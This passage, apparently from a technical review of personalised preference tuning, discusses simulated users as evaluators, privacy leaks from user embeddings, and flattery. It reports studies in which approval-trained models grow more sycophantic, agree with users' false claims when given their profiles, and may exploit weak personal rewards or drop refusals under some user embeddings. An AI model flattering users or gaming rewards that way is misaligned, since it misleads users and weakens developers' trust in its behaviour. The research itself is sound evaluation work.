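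Running more simulated rounds would reduce the random error but not any difference between GPT-4o's choices and people's. The simulated win rates in the original P-DPO paper are therefore weak evidence that P-DPO beats pooled DPO.

### Whether a model can judge as a given person

A simulated judge's main task is to pick the response a particular person would prefer. In *Can LLM be a Personalized Judge?*, Dong, Hu and Collier (2024) tested this by giving GPT-4 a person's profile and having it choose between two responses. GPT-4 matched the person's real choice on 73% of PRISM pairs and 64% of questions from OpinionQA, a collection of American opinion surveys.

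The researchers also asked GPT-4 to rate its certainty from 1 to 100. On the 120 PRISM pairs where it reported high certainty, it was right 108 times, or 90%. They suggest relying on its high-certainty judgements when users' own judgements are unavailable.

However, another test suggests that the profile hardly mattered on PRISM. When the researchers removed everything from the profile except the person's religion, GPT-4 still scored 73%, and 88% on the 92 pairs where its certainty was high. They explain that one of the two responses was often obviously better, regardless of who was asking. The high-certainty pairs may therefore be mostly ones on which everyone would agree, and such pairs can't show whether a personalised model is better than a pooled one. On PersonalRewardBench, which filtered out many of these pairs, prompted judges given demographics did little better than chance.

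On OpinionQA the profile did help, since accuracy fell to 59% when GPT-4 knew only the person's religion. The researchers also gave 300 of these questions and profiles to people. The majority vote of three people was right 63% of the time, compared with 62% for GPT-4. The limit on accuracy seems to be how little a profile reveals about someone's opinions, so a more capable model might not do much better with the same information.

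### Simulators trained on human behaviour

One response is to write richer profiles. *DeepPersona* (2025) generates synthetic people with far more attributes than earlier methods, and in its tests this improved personalisation and the match with survey answers. *Learning User Representations to Improve Simulation Fidelity* (Mehri, Laban and colleagues, October 2026) trains a model to write better descriptions of real users. The model reads a conversation and describes the user, and a simulator then tries to recreate the conversation from the description. Feedback on where the two conversations differ is used to improve the description. On conversations from seven datasets, including PRISM, the trained four-billion-parameter model produced more faithful simulations than GPT-5.5, as judged by a language model.

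Other researchers train the simulator itself. In *HumanLM*, Wu, Choi and colleagues (2026) reward a model for matching the stance, emotions and values in what a real user wrote, not just the wording. In a live test, 111 people replied to a Reddit post and compared their reply with three simulated ones. HumanLM's reply was the closest for 41%, compared with 31% and 28% for the other two models.

In *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a simulator on PRISM users' messages and rewarded it when a language model couldn't tell its messages from the real user's. Human judges who had seen the user's history took the simulator's message for the real one 57% of the time. But a version trained only to imitate messages fooled them 49% of the time, so this test may not be hard to pass.

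These simulators clearly write more like users than GPT-4o did in PRISM-X. But the tests measure only their writing, and testing personalisation requires simulators that prefer the same answers as the users they imitate. A simulator could copy a user's spelling and tone perfectly and still choose a response that the user would not.

Skill at one kind of simulation may not carry over to another either. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, compared 31 simulators with 451 people on customer-service tasks. They combined measures of behaviour, task success and ratings into an index from 0 to 100. The best simulator scored 76, while different groups of people scored 93 when compared with each other. Four models trained specifically to simulate people, including a version of HumanLM, scored between 47 and 67, below most general-purpose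 models. The same customer-service agent succeeded on 64% of tasks with people and on up to 78% with simulators, which tended to be more cooperative and to give all the necessary details at once.

### Using simulation well

Simulation is still useful while a developer is building a system. Dong and colleagues, who compared eight methods, point out that a simulation needn't be perfect to help researchers develop better algorithms. Developers can use a simulator to quickly rule out a method that fails to learn even an obvious preference, or to compare twenty settings before testing the best two with people. *Persona Generators* (2026) adds that developers can create simulated users with unusual views, whom a small human sample might miss. It recommends using such personas alongside human participants, not in place of them.

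Before relying on a simulator, a developer should test it on real users' held-out choices, then swap the users' profiles to check that the simulator isn't just judging general quality. Including some of the user's past choices in the profile also helps, provided none of them appear in the test.

Each comparison should be repeated with the models in different orders. With four models, four orders are enough to put every model in every position once. Using different language models to write the answers and to judge them reduces the risk that a method wins by matching one model's simulation of a user. Kirk and colleagues also recommend starting conversations from current news topics and checking that simulated users write like people. Papers should also state whom their simulated users represent. Of the 63 studies that *Whose Personae?* (2025) reviewed, 43% aimed at a general population without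 defining it, and only 35% discussed how representative their personas were.

Finally, real people should repeat part of the test. Zhou and colleagues suggest using a smaller set of tasks that covers every domain and includes both easy and hard cases, and reporting whether the ranking of systems stays the same. The smaller the gap between two systems, the more human comparisons are needed to detect it. For a win rate near 50%, a margin of error of five percentage points requires about 400 independent comparisons, and a margin of one point requires about 9,600. Evaluators may therefore have to treat two models as close as P-DPO and pooled DPO as tied.

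## Side effects of training on individual approval

A high win rate shows that people like a model's answers, but people may like an answer because it flatters them. Training on approval can also change behaviour that preference tests don't measure, such as whether the model corrects a false claim or refuses a dangerous request. A developer has to test for these changes separately.

### Flattery and warmth in PRISM-X

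Kirk and colleagues had GPT-5.4 score the PRISM-X models from 1 to 10 on several traits. Sycophancy meant agreeing too much, giving undeserved praise and avoiding disagreement. Relationship-seeking meant acting like a friend instead of a tool, for instance by claiming shared experiences. Specificity meant giving concrete, tailored answers instead of generic ones.

The table compares the two tuned models, pooled DPO and P-DPO, with the two untuned ones, base and prompting. The third column gives the difference in participants' 0–100 ratings associated with one extra point of each trait, after adjusting for length and the other traits. The last column is the product of the second and third.

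| Trait | Increase with tuning | Rating points per trait point | Product |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Specificity | 0.46 | 4.9 | 2.2 |
| Sycophancy | 0.50 | 2.3 | 1.1 |
| Relationship-seeking | 0.63 | 1.1 | 0.7 |

Participants gave higher ratings when responses were more sycophantic, relationship-seeking or specific, but more than half of the combined effect came from specificity, which makes responses better. The association doesn't prove that sycophancy raised the ratings, because someone who is enjoying a conversation may draw warmer replies from the model. Participants' first choices between responses avoid this problem. After adjustment for length, an extra point of sycophancy still raised a response's odds of being the first choice by 10%, and an extra point of specificity raised them by 28%. The effect of relationship-seeking was no longer significant.

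The tuned models still scored at the low end of the scale. P-DPO had the highest averages, 3.1 for sycophancy and 3.6 for relationship-seeking. GPT-5.4 gave nearly the same scores when it graded 50 conversations three times, which shows that its grading was consistent but not that people would judge flattery the same way. Tuning also raised sycophancy by about 0.4 and relationship-seeking by about 0.6 on the new topic, emotional wellbeing.

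These figures combine pooled DPO and P-DPO, so they don't show that personalisation caused the changes. They also overstate the increase over the base model, because the untuned group includes prompting, which scored lowest on all three traits.

The only direct comparison of P-DPO with pooled DPO in the appendices is an analysis of individual replies in conversations with at least three user messages. After adjusting for the model's previous reply and the user's latest message, P-DPO's replies scored 0.08 points higher for sycophancy, with a 95% interval from 0.03 to 0.14. The difference in relationship-seeking was 0.03 points and not significant. Each extra point of sycophancy in one reply predicted 0.39 more in the next, so the gap could grow to about $0.08/(1-0.39) \approx 0.13$ in a long conversation. That is about a quarter of the increase associated with tuning, so most of the extra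 sycophancy seems to come from training on approval rather than from personalisation.

An experiment lasting under an hour can't show how training AI on individual approval affects people over months. Kirk and colleagues cite other research in which sycophantic AI made people behave less prosocially and repeated exposure to relationship-seeking AI led to emotional attachment.

### Telling flattery from deserved agreement

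Agreement is a fault only when the user is wrong, so *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin et al., 2026) tests responses to 3,298 messages, each containing a claim labelled as false, contested or impossible to verify. A language model judge classifies each response, from a strong challenge to explicit validation, and counts a failure only when the claim called for a challenge and didn't get one. The judge's verdicts matched the majority of three human judges on 92% of 299 examples.

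The researchers first applied this grader to existing preference data. In HH-RLHF, the preferred response was more agreeable than the rejected one in 35.5% of pairs and less agreeable in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points in ChatbotArena and 1.5 in Community Alignment. It was often largest where agreement was appropriate, but for false claims about morals or relationships it was 23.4 points in ChatbotArena and −2.3 in Community Alignment. The amount of flattery a model could learn therefore depends heavily on who gave the feedback and what they were asked to judge.

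Training can also amplify a weak incentive. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small Llama model with AI judges whose instructions either emphasised or suppressed one of 20 values, such as supportiveness. The difference in inappropriate agreement between the two conditions grew from 0.3 percentage points after 10 training steps to 3.0 after 1,000. The team chose these values because they expected them to encourage flattery, so the experiment shows that this amplification can happen but doesn't measure how often it does.

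The test messages came from invented people with written profiles, so personalisation could be tested too. Putting the sender's profile just before the message raised inappropriate agreement by 7.0 percentage points on average across 14 models. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. Another person's profile made little difference, so the effect depended on the profile matching the user. However, the messages were designed to tempt models into agreeing, so these numbers don't estimate how often models agree inappropriately in ordinary use.

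*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) used real conversations. Over two weeks, 38 American students each sent a chatbot about 90 of their normal queries. Five models then gave personal advice with and without a memory profile based on a student's conversations. The profile increased overly agreeable advice by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% for GPT 4.1 Mini, with no significant change for Llama 4 Scout or GPT 5.1. However, Llama 4 Scout became 15% more agreeable after a synthetic conversation unrelated to the user. Tests of how a profile affects sycophancy therefore need a control with irrelevant text of similar length.

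In PRISM-X, by contrast, the models with profiles in their prompts were the least sycophantic. Their answers were also the shortest, and sycophancy scores rose with length. Participants chose what to discuss within each topic, so they may rarely have made a claim that needed correcting.

Both studies of profiles supplied them through prompts, and a learned embedding might behave differently. A developer using P-DPO could test this by sending the model the same false claims with the user's own embedding, another user's embedding and the generic one. *OP-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for assistants with memory, includes questions that refer to things the user never told the assistant, to check whether it answers as if the user had.

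### The cost to safety and reasoning

Dong and colleagues tested for a different side effect using RewardBench, which checks whether a reward model scores the better of two responses higher, in categories including safety and reasoning. They ran it on an existing reward model before and after further training on each of their three datasets. They report that tuning to individual users cut safety and reasoning scores by up to 20% when the training data was P-SOUPS or PersonalLLM, but hardly at all when it was the TL;DR summaries. They call this loss the "personalization tax".

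Their appendix gives average scores for separate models for each user and for a pooled model. Each cell shows safety, then reasoning.

| | P-SOUPS | PersonalLLM | TL;DR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 92%, 84% | 92%, 84% | 92%, 84% |
| Separate model for each user | 82%, 77% | 88%, 83% | 93%, 84% |
| Pooled model | 70%, 58% | 83%, 75% | 87%, 83% |

The separate models lost at most 10 points on average, so the 20% figure may describe the worst-affected users. Because the pooled model lost more than the separate models on every dataset, "personalization tax" is a misleading name for a loss that seems to come from further training in general.

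Dong and colleagues attribute the pattern to how much room each dataset leaves for personalisation, which they consider small on TL;DR. That fits the results for the separate models but doesn't explain why pooling did more damage. A likelier explanation is that the training data covered mostly style and content preferences, and nothing in the loss preserved what the model had already learned about safety and reasoning. On TL;DR, the original model already predicted choices about as well as the retrained ones, so there was little for training to change. On P-SOUPS, the pooled model was trained on contradictory choices, and it changed a great deal but still predicted them no better than chance.

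These are scores for reward models, and a language model trained with a KL penalty might change less. A tester should therefore run the same safety, reasoning and false-claim tests on the language model before tuning, after pooled DPO, and after personalised tuning with many different embeddings. The safety tests should include harmless requests that sound dangerous, because a model can lose points by refusing too much as well as too little.

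An average over users isn't enough to test refusals, because one user embedding in a hundred might make the model comply with a request that it refuses under the others. At that rate, testing 300 randomly chosen embeddings gives a $1 - 0.99^{300} \approx 95\%$ chance of including at least one such embedding. Testing the users with the most extreme weights also makes sense.

*One Adapts to Any* (2026), which introduced MRM, warns that a reward learned from one person's limited feedback is especially easy for a model to exploit. It suggests combining personal rewards with a shared safety model. Adding the two scores can still favour an unsafe answer. If an unsafe answer has a personal reward of 6 and a safety score of −3, while a safe one scores 1 on both, the unsafe answer wins by 3 to 2. The developer can prevent this by first removing every answer with a negative safety score, however high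 its personal reward.

### Which preferences to personalise

In a 2024 article for *Nature Machine Intelligence*, *The benefits, risks and bounds of personalizing the alignment of large language models ...*, Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues argue that the benefits and risks of personalisation are closely connected. A personalised model could serve people whose dialect, disability or values the default model handles badly, and give them more control. But a more useful assistant may encourage dependence, and people may become attached to a more empathetic one or disclose too much to it. If models confirm what each user already believes, society may become more polarised.

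The article proposes limits at three levels, and a lower level can't override a higher one. The law rules out some content for everyone, such as child abuse material or incitement to genocide. Within the law, each organisation sets its own limits on contested behaviour. One company might let users align a model with far-left or far-right values, while another allows only more moderate positions. Users control whatever remains, such as reading level and style.

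Training without personalisation also favours some people's preferences over others. The article describes ordinary preference training as the "tyranny of the crowdworker", since it typically relies on feedback from fewer than 100 people who follow guidelines written by a few developers. Pooling their feedback then favours the majority among them, as in the length example. This is a good argument for personalising matters of taste, but a much weaker one where factual accuracy is concerned, because a user's preference doesn't make an answer true.

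The three levels determine who may set limits, but they leave the hardest decisions to companies, which may profit when people spend longer with a flattering model. A reasonable starting point is to let users set preferences that mainly affect themselves and are easy to reverse, which usually include length, format and tone. The model's answer about whether a medical claim is true shouldn't depend on who asks, and neither should its willingness to help hurt someone.

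Many requests involve both style and fact. One user may want a blunt correction and another a gentle one, but both should get the correction. With values, it is harder to separate what should vary by user from what should stay the same. A religious user may reasonably want a religious answer to a question about grief, and someone asking about abortion may want help thinking it through from within their own tradition. The model can give such answers without misreporting the evidence or implying that everyone agrees.

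Flattery is difficult to handle because people reward it but may not want it on reflection. The 2024 article does not claim that personalised models give people what they would endorse on reflection. A user's written instructions can help. If they ask for honest criticism, the developer has a good reason not to train on that user's choices of empty praise, even though those choices are genuine feedback.

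P-DPO could also include a safeguard for shared standards. The developer would collect pairs of responses where the right choice is the same for everyone, such as one that corrects a user's mistake and one that agrees with it, and train on them with many different users' embeddings. This should teach the model to keep to those standards whichever embedding it receives, though only testing could confirm that it works for new users.

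### What participants found acceptable

In PRISM-X, Kirk and colleagues also asked participants about six sources of information for personalisation. Participants used 0–100 sliders to say whether each source would be useful, leave them in control and feel comfortable. The table gives the average of the three answers for each source, calculated from the regression results.

| Source of information | Acceptability |
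| --- | --- |
| Written instructions | 76 |
| Ratings of answers | 73 |
| Full chat history | 64 |
| Demographics | 61 |
| Psychological characteristics | 50 |
| Physical reactions, recorded by camera | 36 |

Kirk and colleagues class the first two as active, because the user makes an explicit judgement, and the other four as passive. The active methods average 74 and the passive ones 53. Much of that gap comes from the more intrusive methods. Without the camera, the passive average would be 58. Chat history, which many deployed assistants use, scored about 71 for usefulness but only 58 for control.

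P-DPO learns from ratings, one of the methods that the survey's participants found most acceptable. But they had twice volunteered for studies that involved rating answers, so they may be unusually comfortable with it. The survey's description of the method also didn't mention flattery or what a set of ratings might reveal about a person. According to the 2024 article on bounds, learning from explicit ratings does more to reinforce a user's existing biases than inferring traits from behaviour, although inferring traits makes profiling more likely.

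### What user embeddings can reveal

A user embedding may reveal private information despite containing no readable text. *EpiPersona* (2026), which introduces a preference model tested on PRISM, warns that learned user representations may encode political beliefs, health conditions or income, even if nobody supplied that information. The warning is plausible, but the paper doesn't measure the risk.

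Developers could use PRISM to test whether P-DPO weights reveal personal attributes. They could train a classifier to predict religion or age from some participants' weights, then try it on other participants. If it predicts an attribute better than chance, the weights leak that attribute. Ten weights can't hold much detail, but even a rough guess about someone's religion could harm them if the weights are stored with their name.

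The closest measurement is of a different attack, which tries to determine whether a particular example was in the training data. *Efficient and Privacy-Preserving Soft Prompt Transfer for LLMs* (2025) ran this attack on soft prompts, which consist of the same kind of learned vectors as P-DPO's embeddings. On one dataset, the attack had an AUC of 0.56, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Training with differential privacy, which adds noise to limit what anyone can learn about a single example, reduced this to 0.53. The leak was small, but those prompts were tuned for a task rather than a person, so the result is little evidence of how easily someone could infer a user's traits from an embedding.

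For preference data, a simple form of differential privacy changes some choices at random before they leave the user's device. The device reports the true choice with probability

$$\frac{e^{\varepsilon}}{1+e^{\varepsilon}}$$

where a smaller $\varepsilon$ gives more privacy. At $\varepsilon = 1$, it reports the truth 73% of the time. By the information measure used earlier for slips, thirty such reports are worth about five reliable choices, or about three if the user also slips 11% of the time. With as little feedback as a PRISM participant gives, strong protection of this kind would leave almost nothing to personalise with.

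It also protects only the user's choice. *Privacy Protection in Self-Evolving Personal Agents* (2026) points out that the prompts and responses may be more sensitive. A question about a divorce reveals a lot whichever answer the user preferred. Protecting the whole record requires more noise and a trainer whom users trust with the original data. *Federated Variational Preference Alignment with Gumbel-Softmax Prior for Personalized User Preferences* (2026) instead avoids collecting users' sensitive data in one place, but it warns that extreme personalisation could still create filter bubbles.

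A personalised model's answers can leak information about the user even if the embedding is secure. *InferPriv* (2026) had personalised assistants write routine messages and checked whether a recipient could guess private facts about the user. Across five models, the rate of correct guesses from indirect clues was on average 16.8 percentage points higher than the rate of direct disclosure. In one set of tests, an instruction to protect privacy eliminated direct disclosure, but the recipient could still infer 21–25% of the protected facts. These assistants worked from profiles, but a developer can test a P-DPO model the same way by having it write messages with different users' embeddings and checking what a reader can infer about each user.
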